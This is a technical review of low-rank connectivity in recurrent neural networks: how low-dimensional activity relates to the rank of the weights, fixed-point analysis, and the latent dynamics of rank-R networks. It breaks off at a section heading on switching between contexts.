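# Low-rank structure in trained recurrent neural networks and how it is extracted

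## Recurrent networks, rank and dimension

A recurrent neural network is a set of simple computing units that feed one another, so the network's state at each moment depends on its previous state as well as its current input. Because they carry information forward in time, such networks suit sequences like speech and text. Neuroscientists also use them as models of brain circuits. They train a network on a task that a laboratory animal can perform, then examine its units and connections, all of which they can read, to find out how a circuit of that kind could perform the task.

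A trained recurrent network of 256 units has 65,536 connection strengths, and looking at them one at a time explains little about how the network works. Since the early 2010s, researchers have repeatedly found that a few internal variables, changing according to a small set of equations, can describe what such a network does. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in brain recordings from movement, navigation and working-memory tasks, and it motivates recent models such as those in *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* (2026). The connection strengths form a matrix, which can itself be simple in the precise sense of having low rank. Much of the research concerns how low rank relates to the small number of internal variables, and how to extract the small set of equations from the large matrix.

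### The network equation and its training

Most of this work describes N units in continuous time:

τ dx/dt = −x + Wφ(x) + b u(t)

Here x, the state of the network, is a list of N numbers, one per unit. The function φ, usually tanh, squashes each entry of x into the range from −1 to 1. The result is the unit's output, which is analogous to a neuron's firing rate. W is the N-by-N matrix of recurrent weights. Its entry in row i and column j is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, so Wφ(x) gives every unit a weighted sum of all the units' outputs. The term −x is a leak that makes each unit decay to zero when nothing else drives it, and the time constant τ sets how fast. The input vector b determines how strongly an outside signal u(t) drives each unit. A network with several input signals has one such vector for each.

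The output of the network is a weighted sum of the unit outputs, with weights in the readout vector w:

z(t) = wᵀφ(x(t))

Papers differ in scaling factors, and many add noise to each unit. The equation remains in current use, for instance in *JEDI* (2026), a method that fits recurrent networks to recordings of neural activity. To run it on a computer, one advances the state in short steps of length Δt:

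x(t + Δt) = (1 − Δt/τ) x(t) + (Δt/τ) [Wφ(x(t)) + b u(t)]

If Δt equals τ, the leak cancels the old state, leaving the plain discrete-time network used in machine learning. Both versions are "vanilla" networks, meaning they lack gates, which are trained elements that control how much of the old state a unit keeps.

Training starts from random weights W0, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance g²/N, where g is the initialization strength. In a large network, the eigenvalues of W0 fill a disk of radius g. The modeller then runs the network on examples of the task, measures the loss (the average squared difference between the output z and its target), and uses gradient descent to change each weight by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

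Backpropagation through time finds that direction by unfolding the network, treating each time step as one layer of a feedforward network with the same W between successive layers. Several researchers derived the method independently, and Paul Werbos popularized it in 1990, according to *Reservoir Computing* (2025). A forward pass runs the trial and stores the states. A backward pass then goes from the last time step to the first and computes how much a small change in each unit's state would have changed the loss. The gradient for the connection from unit j to unit i is the sum over all time steps of unit j's output before the step times the sensitivity of the loss to unit i's state after it.

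Each backward step multiplies the sensitivities by the transpose of W, which makes long delays hard to learn. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, explain that in a simplified network without the nonlinearity, the repeated product can grow exponentially if the largest eigenvalue of W exceeds 1, and can vanish if W is small. Over fifty steps, a factor of 1.1 per step compounds to about 117, and a factor of 0.9 to about 0.005.

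After training, W = W0 + ΔW, where ΔW is the change made by training and all N² of its entries are unrestricted. Researchers call the result a "full-rank" network, meaning only that they did not limit the rank of W in advance.

### The tasks

Most of the evidence comes from five small tasks, each with no more than a few input signals and between one and three outputs.

In the flip-flop task, brief positive or negative pulses arrive at random times on separate channels, and each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own channel. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, used a network of 1000 units and three channels, which give eight combinations to store. The two-channel version comes from *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2020). Its supplement specifies a slightly different target,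 in which the output for the channel that did not receive the latest pulse returns to zero. With two channels, either target gives four outcomes to distinguish.

The context-dependent decision task is based on an experiment in which monkeys watched moving coloured dots and, depending on a cue, reported either the main direction of motion or the main colour. In the network version, the network receives two noisy signals and a context cue, and must output the sign of the cued signal's average, regardless of the other signal.

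The remaining three tasks all contain a delay or a sequence. In the pulse comparison task, the network receives two positive pulses some time apart and must indicate which was larger. Schuessler and colleagues drew the pulse heights at random between 0.5 and 1.5 and redrew any pair that differed by less than 0.2. This was the slowest of their tasks to learn, and they allowed up to 6000 rounds of training, compared with 1000 for the flip-flop. In delayed match-to-sample, the network receives two stimuli, each of type A or B, separated by a delay. Its output must be positive if they match and negative if they differ.

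In the K-back task, the network receives a series of unpredictable length, in which each input is +1 or −1, and must output the K-th input from the end. It therefore has to store at least K bits. K-back is the only task here that the experimenter can make steadily harder, by raising K. Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022), in *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, added it because they considered the context task and delayed match-to-sample especially prone to low-dimensional solutions.

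### Rank and the singular value decomposition

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows it has. A matrix of rank one is the outer product of two vectors m and n, written mnᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is mᵢnⱼ. With m = (1, 2, 2) and n = (2, 1, 2), the rows are (2, 1, 2), (4, 2, 4) and (4, 2, 4), all multiples of n. As a connection matrix, mnᵀ combines the unit outputs φ(x) into a single number, nᵀφ(x), and feeds that number back into the network along the direction m.

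A matrix of rank R is a sum of R such products. For networks, the usual form is

W = (1/N) (m₁n₁ᵀ + … + m_R n_Rᵀ)

The vectors m and n that make up a rank-R connectivity matrix are called connectivity vectors, and the coordinate of the network's state along one of the m directions is a latent variable, κ. For N units, specifying the matrix takes about 2NR numbers instead of N². With 256 units and rank two, that is 1,024 numbers instead of 65,536.

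Few matrices have this form exactly. Take the matrix W with rows (4, 4, 2), (8, 4, 6) and (6, 2, 9). No row is a combination of the other two, so the rank is three, the highest a 3-by-3 matrix can have. The singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size:

W = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + s₃p₃q₃ᵀ

The vectors p all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors q. The sizes s are the singular values. For this W the pieces are:

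| Singular value s | Direction written, p | Direction read, q |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | (1, 2, 2)/3 | (2, 1, 2)/3 |
| 4 | (2, 1, −2)/3 | (1, 2, −2)/3 |
| 1 | (2, −2, 1)/3 | (−2, 2, 1)/3 |

The squared singular values add up to 273, as do the squared entries of W, and the piece of size 16 accounts for 256 of that, or 94 percent. Truncation keeps only the largest k pieces. With k = 2, the rows become, after rounding, (4.4, 3.6, 1.8), (7.6, 4.4, 6.2) and (6.2, 1.8, 8.9). No entry changes by more than 0.45, so by this measure W is nearly a matrix of rank two.

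The measure can be misleading for a network. Suppose the unit outputs φ(x) are proportional to (−2, 2, 1). The full W then sends back a signal proportional to (2, −2, 1), while the truncated matrix sends back zero, because φ(x) lies entirely along the input direction of the discarded piece. Singular values rank the pieces by how strongly each acts on a state along its input direction. Whether the network ever visits such states depends on the task and the dynamics, and cannot be determined from a decomposition of W alone.

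### Counting the directions in a cloud of states

Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the same mathematics to the network's activity instead of its weights. Each state x recorded over many trials is a point in a space with N axes, and together these points form a cloud. PCA finds the direction along which the cloud spreads most, then the direction of greatest spread perpendicular to it, and so on. To compute these directions, one subtracts the average state from each recorded state, makes the results the columns of a matrix and takes its SVD. The squared singular values are proportional to the variance along each direction.

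If two principal components out of a hundred account for 97 percent of the variance, the states lie close to a plane, and the activity is two-dimensional by a 95 percent criterion. This count depends on the threshold and includes only straight directions. States on a circle therefore count as two-dimensional, although a single variable, the angle, locates them. PCA ranks directions by variance, much as the SVD of the weights ranks them by singular value, and a direction with little variance can still matter to the output.

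### Full-rank weights, few variables

The dimension of a trained network's activity and the rank of its weight matrix W can differ greatly. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks*, Krause, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained networks of 100 units, with 10,000 recurrent weights each, on a context-dependent decision task and on generating sine waves. Fewer than ten directions held over 95 percent of the variance of the activity, but the singular values of W fell off slowly. In an example network for the context task, W needed 88 of its 100 singular components to keep the loss within four times the original, which is a generous threshold. When Krause and colleagues instead selected directions by their effect on the network's dynamics, 15 were enough.

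Later work has found the same contrast. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics* (2025) trained several copies of a fully connected network on each of a set of delayed decision tasks. Some copies came to oscillate and others to ramp up or decay, with comparable performance, and the activity related to the decision generally stayed within a few directions. *Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025) used a single variable, κ, to describe the motion near a region where a network's state slows down. The equation is dκ/dt = r + κ², with one adjustable parameter r, and the learning difficulties it predicts also appeared in full-rank networks trained on working-memory tasks.

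So W has N² free numbers and keeps its full rank through training, while a few variables often describe what the network does. Part of the difficulty is verbal. "Low-dimensional" can refer to four different things, and the presence of one does not in general guarantee the others:

- The activity: the states of the network stay close to a few directions, as PCA measures them.
- The weights W: the whole recurrent matrix has a small rank, usually because the modeller imposed it.
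- The weight change ΔW: what training added is close to a matrix of small rank, even if W0, and with it W, is not.
- The part of W that is in use: a few directions of the matrix are enough to reproduce the behaviour, whatever the rank of the rest.

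## Low-dimensional activity, and why it does not show that the weights are low-rank

Low-dimensional activity is the easiest of the four properties to observe, because measuring it takes only recorded states and no knowledge of the connections. A count of principal components depends on a threshold, so many researchers prefer the participation ratio, which has none. If λ₁, …, λ_N are the variances along the N principal components, it is

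D = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_N²)

*Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) explains that the participation ratio, D, is close to K when K variances are similar and much larger than the rest. Variances of 9 and 1 give D = 100/82, or about 1.2, whereas a 95 percent variance threshold would count two dimensions. Theorists often divide D by the number of neurons, N, to express it as a fraction of the available directions.

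The participation ratio also depends on which variables one records, since the states x and the unit outputs φ(x) have different ratios unless φ is linear. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) contrasts the participation ratio with the dimension of the attractor (the set of states on which the network settles), which does not depend on that choice.

### Fixed points and slow points

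A dimension count leaves open what the network does within those dimensions. Sussillo and Barak looked for the answer in the places where the state stops moving or nearly stops. Measure time in units of τ, hold the input u constant, and write the network equation as dx/dt = F(x), with F(x) = −x + Wφ(x) + bu. Their method minimizes

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state. It is zero exactly at the fixed points, where the state does not move at all. Simply running the network would find only the stable fixed points, to which nearby states return. Running it backward would find points that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others, and these turned out to matter most. Because q can have many minima, Sussillo and Barak started the search many times, from states that the network had passed through while doing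 the task.

The next step is linearization. Close to a fixed point x*, a small displacement δ approximately follows dδ/dt = Jδ, where the Jacobian J has the entries

Jᵢⱼ = −δᵢⱼ + Wᵢⱼ φ′(xⱼ*)

Here δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, and φ′ is the slope of φ. A displacement along an eigenvector of J shrinks if the real part of its eigenvalue is negative and grows if the real part is positive. A nonzero imaginary part makes the state rotate.

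A single unit with a recurrent weight of 2 stores one bit. Its equation, dx/dt = −x + 2 tanh(x), has fixed points at 0 and at about ±1.92. The Jacobian is −1 + 2 = 1 at zero and about −0.83 at the other two points. A state near zero therefore moves away and settles at the outer point on its side. To flip the bit, an input pulse has to push the state past zero.

Sussillo and Barak found the same kind of arrangement in their 1000-unit network for the three-channel flip-flop task. They started 600 searches from states visited during transitions between memories and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of stored signs. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious function. The other 16 were saddles with one unstable direction and 999 stable ones. Plotted along the first three principal components, the saddles lay between the stable states. States from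 a large region move toward such a saddle, then leave it one of two ways along its unstable direction.

To test whether the network used a saddle, they took the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) and raised the height of the input pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulses got stronger, the state came closer to the saddle before returning, until a pulse was strong enough to move it to the new memory. This is better evidence than the map of fixed points alone, because it tests a consequence of the proposed mechanism by changing the input. Some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them. Nobody had designed the network to use saddles.

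Linearization can also work far from a fixed point. A second network, with 200 units, had to output a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, selected by a constant input. Each input level had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, with two unstable directions. The imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues matched the required frequency across the whole range, even though the state circled at a distance from the fixed point.

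A third network, of 100 units, had to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires storing two continuous values. Most of the structure consisted of slow points rather than true fixed points. At a slow point, q is small but not zero, so the drift is negligible over a trial. The slow points formed a two-dimensional surface, and at each of them two modes had eigenvalues close to zero and the rest decayed quickly. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with a series of linear systems, always using the one at the slow point nearest to the current state. The replacement stored a new pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but its error in moving the previous value into second place was 0.074, which is large for pulses between −1 and 1. They described all three tasks as intentionally simple and left open whether the method would help on higher-dimensional problems.

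### Training a linear model together with the network

The nearest slow point is a guess, and errors build up when one linear system hands over to the next. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, dealt with both problems during training. They trained a recurrent network together with a second model that has its own state a and is linear around a point e, which may change at every step:

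a(t) − e = J(e) [a(t−1) − e] + B(e) [u(t) − u*]

J(e) and B(e) contain the derivatives of the recurrent network's one-step update with respect to its state and its input, u* is a reference input, and a small feedforward network computes e from a(t−1). The linear model therefore has no weights of its own except those of the feedforward network. The training loss has four parts. The first two are the task errors of the recurrent network and the linear model. The third penalizes movement of e under the recurrent network's update, which pushes e toward a fixed point, and the fourth penalizes the distance between the two models' states.

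After training, the linear model could run through a whole trial by itself and stay close to the recurrent network. With ordinary linearization, Smith and colleagues had to restart the approximation from the network's true state at every step, and the error was still larger. The trained model also gives each state its own point e, so nobody has to search for fixed points afterwards.

However, the procedure can change the network it is meant to explain. Smith and colleagues trained a gated network of 100 units on three-channel memory. When trained alone, the network had the usual stable states with saddles between them. Training it with the linear model instead produced eight marginally stable points, with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. (In discrete time, an eigenvalue of 1 means that a displacement neither grows nor shrinks.) The saddles also became marginally stable. The same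 changes occurred when training with the linear model started from the weights of the network trained alone. The fit therefore improves partly because the network's dynamics move toward ones that a linear model can follow.

Joint training made little difference to how a vanilla network of 128 units solved a version of the context-dependent decision task in which it had to output the running total of the cued signal. In each context the network had a line attractor, a line of states at which it could rest, and its position along the line stored the total. One mode had an eigenvalue of 1 and the others decayed quickly. The eigenvector that determines how far an input moves the state along the line was closely aligned with the relevant input and almost perpendicular to the irrelevant one. So whether joint training preserves the original network's solution has to be checked for each task by comparing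 the two networks' fixed points.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem, which justifies inferring the behaviour near a fixed point from its linearization, does not cover marginally stable points, such as those on a line attractor or the eight memory points above. Smith and colleagues reported that this had caused no major trouble in practice.

### From the activity back to the weights

The flip-flop network of Sussillo and Barak stored its memories in a few dimensions, but its weights were not low-rank. Their training algorithm, FORCE, adjusted only the three readout vectors, and fixed connections fed the three outputs back into the network. This feedback adds three outer products to the recurrent matrix, each of a feedback vector and a readout vector. ΔW therefore had rank three by construction, while W0 remained a full random matrix connecting 1000 units.

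Krause and colleagues tested the relation by measuring activity at several stages of training in networks whose recurrent weights could all change. Before the first update, when W was purely random, the activity already had fewer than ten dimensions by the same 95 percent criterion. It stayed below ten dimensions throughout training, and the singular values of W changed little.

They attributed the low starting dimension to the scale of the initial weights, g = 1. In a large network without input, activity dies out if g is below 1 and becomes chaotic if g is above 1, so a network at the boundary produces little activity of its own. Its states mostly follow the inputs, and these tasks have at most four. Low-dimensional activity in the trained network is therefore not evidence that training produced low-rank weights, because the activity was already low-dimensional before training.

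Suppose the unit outputs φ(x) always stay within a D-dimensional subspace, and let P be the matrix that projects onto it. Then Pφ(x) = φ(x), so WPφ(x) = Wφ(x) at every moment, and a network with weights WP follows exactly the same trajectories as the original. WP has rank at most D, while W can have any rank. In a network of 100 units whose outputs stay within ten dimensions, the trajectories determine how W acts on those ten dimensions but not on the other ninety, which leaves 9,000 of its 10,000 free parameters undetermined. A low-rank matrix can therefore produce the activity even if W is not low-rank.

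Real activity stays close to a low-dimensional subspace but does not lie exactly in it, and the small remainder can matter. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) trained networks to find a reward by keeping track of their position. Holding the sixth principal component fixed, which explained 4.1 percent of the variance, cut performance by 93 percent on trials without a cue to the reward's location.

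### What sets the dimension in an untrained network

Theory gives a more exact account for large random networks. According to *Dimension of activity in random neural networks* (2022), when all weights are independent the participation ratio rises with g, but it stays well below N however large g becomes. Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the calculation to weights with structure. They built W from M random rank-one pieces,

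W = s₁m₁n₁ᵀ + … + s_M m_M n_Mᵀ

where M grows in proportion to N, the entries of the vectors m and n are independent with variance 1/N, and the strengths s are free to choose. Two numbers then determine the dimension of the activity:

g² = (s₁² + … + s_M²) / N

ρ = (s₁² + … + s_M²)² / [N (s₁⁴ + … + s_M⁴)]

The parameter g sets the size of individual weights, whose variance is g²/N, as in W0. The parameter ρ is the effective rank, which is the participation ratio of the squared strengths divided by N. If K pieces have equal strength and the rest have none, ρ is K/N. The number of pieces, M, can be larger than N, so ρ can exceed 1. As ρ goes to infinity, W approaches a matrix of independent entries.

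The dimension of the activity increases with both numbers. When a few pieces dominate W, the units' inputs share the same few fluctuations, which raises the covariances between units and lowers the participation ratio. The statistics of each unit's input depend only on g, so a single unit's activity looks the same whatever the effective rank. Recording units one at a time would therefore not reveal this structure.

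Just above g = 1, where chaotic activity begins, the activity dimension D equals the value for independent weights divided by (1 + 1/ρ), and the value for independent weights is proportional to (g − 1)³. A network with independent weights and g = 1.05 therefore has the same activity dimension as one with g = 1.1 and an effective rank ρ of 1/7, even though the first has no low-rank structure. The second network is twice as far from the threshold, which multiplies D by eight, but its lower effective rank divides D by eight. So even within this model, one cannot infer the rank of the weights from the dimension of the activity without knowing g.

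The result holds for untrained, chaotic networks in which the vectors m and n of each piece are unrelated. If they overlap, two numbers no longer suffice, and strong overlaps of either sign lower the dimension further. Clark and colleagues found large overlaps in the wiring of the fruit fly's central brain. They also noted that training on simple tasks often adds a small, fixed number of strong pieces to the initial weights, a case their model was not built for. For trained networks, the theory is best treated as a warning against inferring low-rank weights from low-dimensional activity. It gives no formula for recovering the rank.

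The same problem arises with brain recordings. Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman (2026), in *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings*, compared random networks with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys. Cortical activity typically stays correlated with its own past for about 100 milliseconds, and a reaching movement lasts about a second. One movement therefore supplies roughly ten independent samples, each of which can add about one new direction, so the measured dimension is low almost regardless of the wiring. When they accounted for the short measurement time, the dimension of the random networks' activity matched that of the recordings. They concluded that dimension alone cannot distinguish random from structured wiring, and proposed comparing how the directions of the activity change between behavioural conditions.

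### A case where activity and weights agree

Low-dimensional activity and low-rank weights do sometimes occur together. In *Low-Dimensional Manifolds Support Multiplexed Integrations in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Fanthomme and Monasson (2021) trained networks of 1000 units to keep running totals of D separate signals, with older inputs gradually fading. The trained W had D large singular values and many small ones. The total input to each unit, before the nonlinearity, stayed close to the D output directions of the large components. For two signals and ReLU units, which output max(0, input), the part outside those directions was on average 0.013 times the size of the part inside. The agreement was much looser with sigmoidal units, which saturate, where the ratio was 0.33. Inputs pointing in random directions would give a ratio above 20.

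With one signal and ReLU units, about half the units are active when the total is positive and the other half when it is negative, so the unit outputs lie on two half-lines that meet at zero. One variable is enough to specify every state, but PCA gives two dimensions.

The starting weights explain much of the agreement. Fanthomme and Monasson generally began with recurrent weights that were zero or small, so almost all the large components of the final W came from training. The many small singular values depended on the initial weights and the learning algorithm, and their components need not affect the activity if the directions they read are perpendicular to the inputs. Even with small initial weights, the agreement can fail. When Fanthomme and Monasson required each unit's outgoing connections to be either all positive or all negative, as in real neurons, W gained another large component,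 the largest of all. It seemed to serve only to satisfy the sign constraint, since the direction it wrote was nearly perpendicular to every readout vector.

Fixed-point analysis also does not identify which components of W matter, although it uses all of W to compute F and the Jacobian. It locates the stable states, saddles and slow surfaces, and gives a mechanism that one can test by changing the input, as Sussillo and Barak did with the pulse. But each eigenvector of the Jacobian combines contributions from all the components of W. To trace a saddle or a line attractor to particular connections, one must either remove parts of W and rerun the network, or start from a matrix of known low rank and derive the dynamics from its connectivity vectors.

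## How low-rank weights produce a small latent dynamical system

If W is exactly a sum of a few outer products, the latent dynamical system follows from the network equation by algebra, and nobody has to record any activity to find it. The starting point is

W = (1/N) (m₁n₁ᵀ + … + m_R n_Rᵀ)

with time again in units of τ and, to keep the formulas short, a single input signal u.

### From N equations to R

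Substituting this W into the network equation gives

dx/dt = −x + f₁m₁ + … + f_R m_R + u b, with f_r = (1/N) n_rᵀφ(x)

Each f is a single number. Whatever the N units are doing, the recurrent weights can push the state only along the vectors m, and the input can push it only along b. The leak shrinks the state without pushing it in any new direction. Any part of the state outside the span of these vectors therefore decays, to 37 percent after one time constant and to less than 1 percent after five. What remains is

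x(t) = κ₁(t) m₁ + … + κ_R(t) m_R + v(t) b

The coefficients κ are the latent variables. The two sides of the network equation match if each coefficient follows its own equation:

dκ_r/dt = −κ_r + (1/N) Σ_j n_{r,j} φ(x_j)

dv/dt = −v + u

Here n_{r,j} is the entry of n_r for unit j, and v is a smoothed copy of the input. The state of unit j is x_j = κ₁m_{1,j} + … + κ_R m_{R,j} + v b_j, so the right-hand side of the first equation depends only on v and the latent variables, which makes the system closed. A rank-two network of 1000 units has two such equations. Each sum runs over all 1000 units, but its value is a fixed function of κ₁, κ₂ and v that one can compute and plot.

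Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, noted that these equations hold for a network of any size, whatever the entries of the vectors. They chose vectors m orthogonal to each other and to the inputs, which makes it easy to recover a latent variable from a recorded state, as κ_r = m_rᵀx/|m_r|². *Relating local connectivity and global dynamics in recurrent excitatory-inhibitory networks* notes that if the network starts outside the span of these vectors, its starting state can be treated as one more input.

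The state x can thus vary in as many dimensions as the number of latent variables plus the number of inputs. A rank-one network for the context-dependent decision task receives two signals and two context cues, so x can vary in five dimensions although the network has only one latent variable. The unit outputs φ(x) lie on a curved surface that can extend into many more dimensions, because φ acts on each unit separately.

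### What m and n do

In a rank-one network, m determines the direction of recurrent activity, and n determines which patterns of unit outputs produce it. The overlap of two such vectors is the average over units of the product of their entries. For m = (1, 2, 2) and n = (2, 1, 2) from the first section, the overlap is (2 + 2 + 4)/3, or 8/3. Multiplying m by W = (1/N)mnᵀ scales m by the overlap, so the overlap is the only nonzero eigenvalue of W. In a rank-R network, the overlaps of every n with every m form an R-by-R matrix whose eigenvalues are the nonzero eigenvalues of W.

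Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, used these roles to design networks by hand. Their simplest task required an output in response to stimulus A and none in response to stimulus B, each a random input vector. They set m equal to the readout vector w and n equal to the input vector of A. Stimulus A therefore pushes the state along n, so κ becomes nonzero and the state also moves along m, producing an output. The input vector of B is nearly perpendicular to n, as two random vectors in a large network usually are, so κ and the output stay near zero. With the same weights, the activity is two-dimensional for A and one-dimensional for B.

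A feedforward network could do this task equally well. Recurrence becomes useful when n overlaps with m, because activity along m then feeds back into itself.

### A linear network with a longer memory

Suppose first that φ(x) = x and that m and n have an overlap of 0.9. Without input, the state is κm, and the latent equation becomes

dκ/dt = −κ + 0.9κ = −0.1κ

The activity of an isolated unit decays with time constant τ, but κ decays ten times more slowly. If τ is 100 milliseconds, the network retains a trace of past activity for about a second. The response to a constant input is also ten times larger, so an input that adds 1 to the right-hand side drives κ to 10, where the leak and feedback together cancel the input.

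For any overlap below 1, the time constant is multiplied by 1/(1 − overlap). An overlap of exactly 1 cancels the leak, so κ adds up its input without decay and the direction m becomes a line attractor. Long memories require precise weights, because an overlap of 0.99 multiplies the time constant by 100 but an overlap of 0.98 multiplies it by only 50. In a linear network, κ grows without limit when the overlap is above 1.

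### A tanh network with two stable states

With φ = tanh, the units saturate and the growth stops. Draw the entries of m from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, and let n = 2m, which makes the overlap about 2. Without input, x_j = κm_j and

dκ/dt = −κ + (2/N) Σ_j m_j tanh(κm_j)

In a large network the sum approaches an average over the normal distribution, and integration by parts turns the equation into

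dκ/dt = −κ + 2G(κ)κ

The gain G(κ) is the average slope of tanh at the units' current states. Near κ = 0, every unit is close to the steepest point of tanh, where the slope is 1, so dκ/dt ≈ κ. Small displacements therefore grow at rate 1, and the zero state is unstable. As κ increases, more units saturate and the gain falls. At κ = 0.5 the gain is about 0.83 and the feedback is also about 0.83, which exceeds the leak of 0.5, so κ keeps rising. At κ = 2 the gain is about 0.36 and the feedback is about 1.46, which is less than the leak of 2, so κ falls. The feedback and leak balance where the gain is exactly one half, at κ ≈ ±1.34. Displacements near either point shrink at a rate of about 0.72, so both points are stable.

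The single unit in the previous section had the same feedback strength of 2, but its stable states were at ±1.92. The network's gain falls sooner because units with large entries in m saturate while κ is still small. Units also differ in their stable activity. When κ is 1.34, a unit with m_j = 0.5 is at 0.67 and one with m_j = −2 is at −2.68. A recording would therefore show a varied population, and the fact that the network stores one bit could not be inferred from any one unit.

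The gain never exceeds 1, so an overlap below 1 cannot sustain any state except zero. When the overlap is just above 1, κ changes very slowly near zero. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic used this slow change in a task that required an output only if the average of a noisy signal exceeded a set level. The network starts in the lower of two stable states, and a strong enough signal makes it jump to the upper one. Bringing the overlap closer to 1 lets the network average the signal over a longer time but also lowers the signal level at which it jumps, so a designer cannot set the two independently by adjusting the overlap alone.

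Replacing the sum with an average is exact only in the limit of infinitely many units. With 1000 units, random sampling gives an overlap of 2 ± 0.09, so each network settles at a slightly different κ.

### Adding a random part

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic studied a more general matrix, W = W0 + (1/N)mnᵀ, where W0 is a full random matrix of strength g, independent of m and n. The state no longer stays in a plane, because W0 scatters activity over all N directions, but the average input to unit i over many draws of W0 is still κm_i plus the external input. W0 also spreads the units over a wider range of tanh, which lowers the gain and therefore κ. When g is large enough, W0 produces chaotic fluctuations as well.

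The outcome depends on how strong the random part is relative to the low-rank part. If the random part is much stronger, κ is zero and the activity is chaotic and unstructured, as in a purely random network. If the two are comparable, the network can fluctuate chaotically around either of two states with opposite signs of κ, and its activity can change very slowly. In the designed networks, the readout averaged out the scatter, and its error shrank in proportion to 1/√N. The latent variable can therefore still control the output of a network whose weight matrix has full rank.

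### What higher rank adds

With more pairs of vectors, the possible behaviour depends on the eigenvalues of the overlap matrix. Beiran and colleagues analysed a single population of units, whose entries in the vectors m and n come from one multivariate normal distribution with mean zero. If the real eigenvalues above 1 are all different, each produces a pair of fixed points on opposite sides of zero, and only the pair for the largest eigenvalue is stable.

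Suppose a rank-two network has an overlap matrix with eigenvalues 3 and 2. At the fixed points associated with eigenvalue 2, a displacement along the eigenvector for 3 grows at a rate of 3/2 − 1 = 0.5, so the state moves away. At the fixed points associated with eigenvalue 3, a displacement along the other eigenvector shrinks at a rate of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The network therefore has two stable fixed points, two saddles, and an unstable fixed point at zero.

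Two other arrangements produce a different kind of activity:

- A pair of complex eigenvalues σ ± iω, with σ above 1 and larger than the real part of any other eigenvalue, produces a stable oscillation. Its angular frequency is ω/σ, so σ = 2 and ω = 0.8 give one cycle in about 16 time constants.
- Two equal eigenvalues above 1, if the matrix treats all directions in their plane alike, produce a ring of stable states. In a network of finite size the eigenvalues are never quite equal, so the state drifts slowly along the ring until it reaches a fixed point. Usually only two stable ones remain.

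One such population supports at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank. It therefore cannot solve the flip-flop task with two channels, which requires four, or with three channels, which requires eight. A network that solves either version must have further structure in its connectivity vectors.

### What more populations add

Beiran and colleagues found that structure by dividing the units into groups, each with its own distribution of entries. The sum in the latent equation then splits into one part per population, and each part is an overlap multiplied by that population's own gain. With two equal populations and rank one, the equation is

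dκ/dt = −κ + ½ [o₁G(s₁κ) + o₂G(s₂κ)] κ

where o is the overlap of m and n within a population and s is the standard deviation of its entries in m. A population with a large s saturates while κ is still small, which removes it from the sum.

Let population 1 have overlap −4 and s = 5, and population 2 have overlap 5 and s = 1. The total feedback is half the quantity in square brackets. κ grows when the feedback is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

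| κ | Gain of population 1 | Gain of population 2 | Total feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.47 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Near zero, the negative feedback of population 1 nearly cancels the positive feedback of population 2, and κ returns to zero. Once κ exceeds a threshold between 0.1 and 0.5, population 1 has largely saturated, and κ grows until population 2 also saturates, between 1 and 2. The same happens for negative κ. The network therefore has three stable states with a single latent variable, whereas a one-population network cannot have three stable states at any rank.

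Training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. The supplement of *Trained recurrent neural networks develop phase-locked limit cycles in a working memory task* describes a rank-one network with three stable fixed points. Its units fell into two populations. One, with a negative overlap and a large variance in m, held the state at zero. The other, with a positive overlap, produced the two outer states.

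Beiran and colleagues proved that a rank-R network with enough populations can approximate any R-dimensional dynamical system as closely as desired. The latent equation shows why. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the latent variables and a constant input, applies φ, and contributes to the change of κ through its entries in the vectors n. These operations form a feedforward network with one hidden layer of N units, which can approximate any continuous function if N is large enough. The theorem requires that φ is not a polynomial and that the target equations are bounded and piecewise continuous, and it guarantees the fit only within a bounded range of κ. Without the constant input, the dynamics of a tanh network at κ and −κ are always mirror images.

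The theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, but not how many populations it needs or how to find their statistics. *Embedding stochastic dynamics in latent manifolds of recurrent neural networks* uses the same equivalence to train networks. It fits the hidden-layer network directly to the desired equations, without running the recurrent network through time, and then obtains the recurrent weights from the fitted network. The paper reports a 64-unit network that reproduces a two-variable noisy van der Pol oscillator and a 512-unit network that reproduces the three-variable chaotic Lorenz system. Rank fixes the number of latent variables, but a complicated system may still need many units.

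### Switching between contexts

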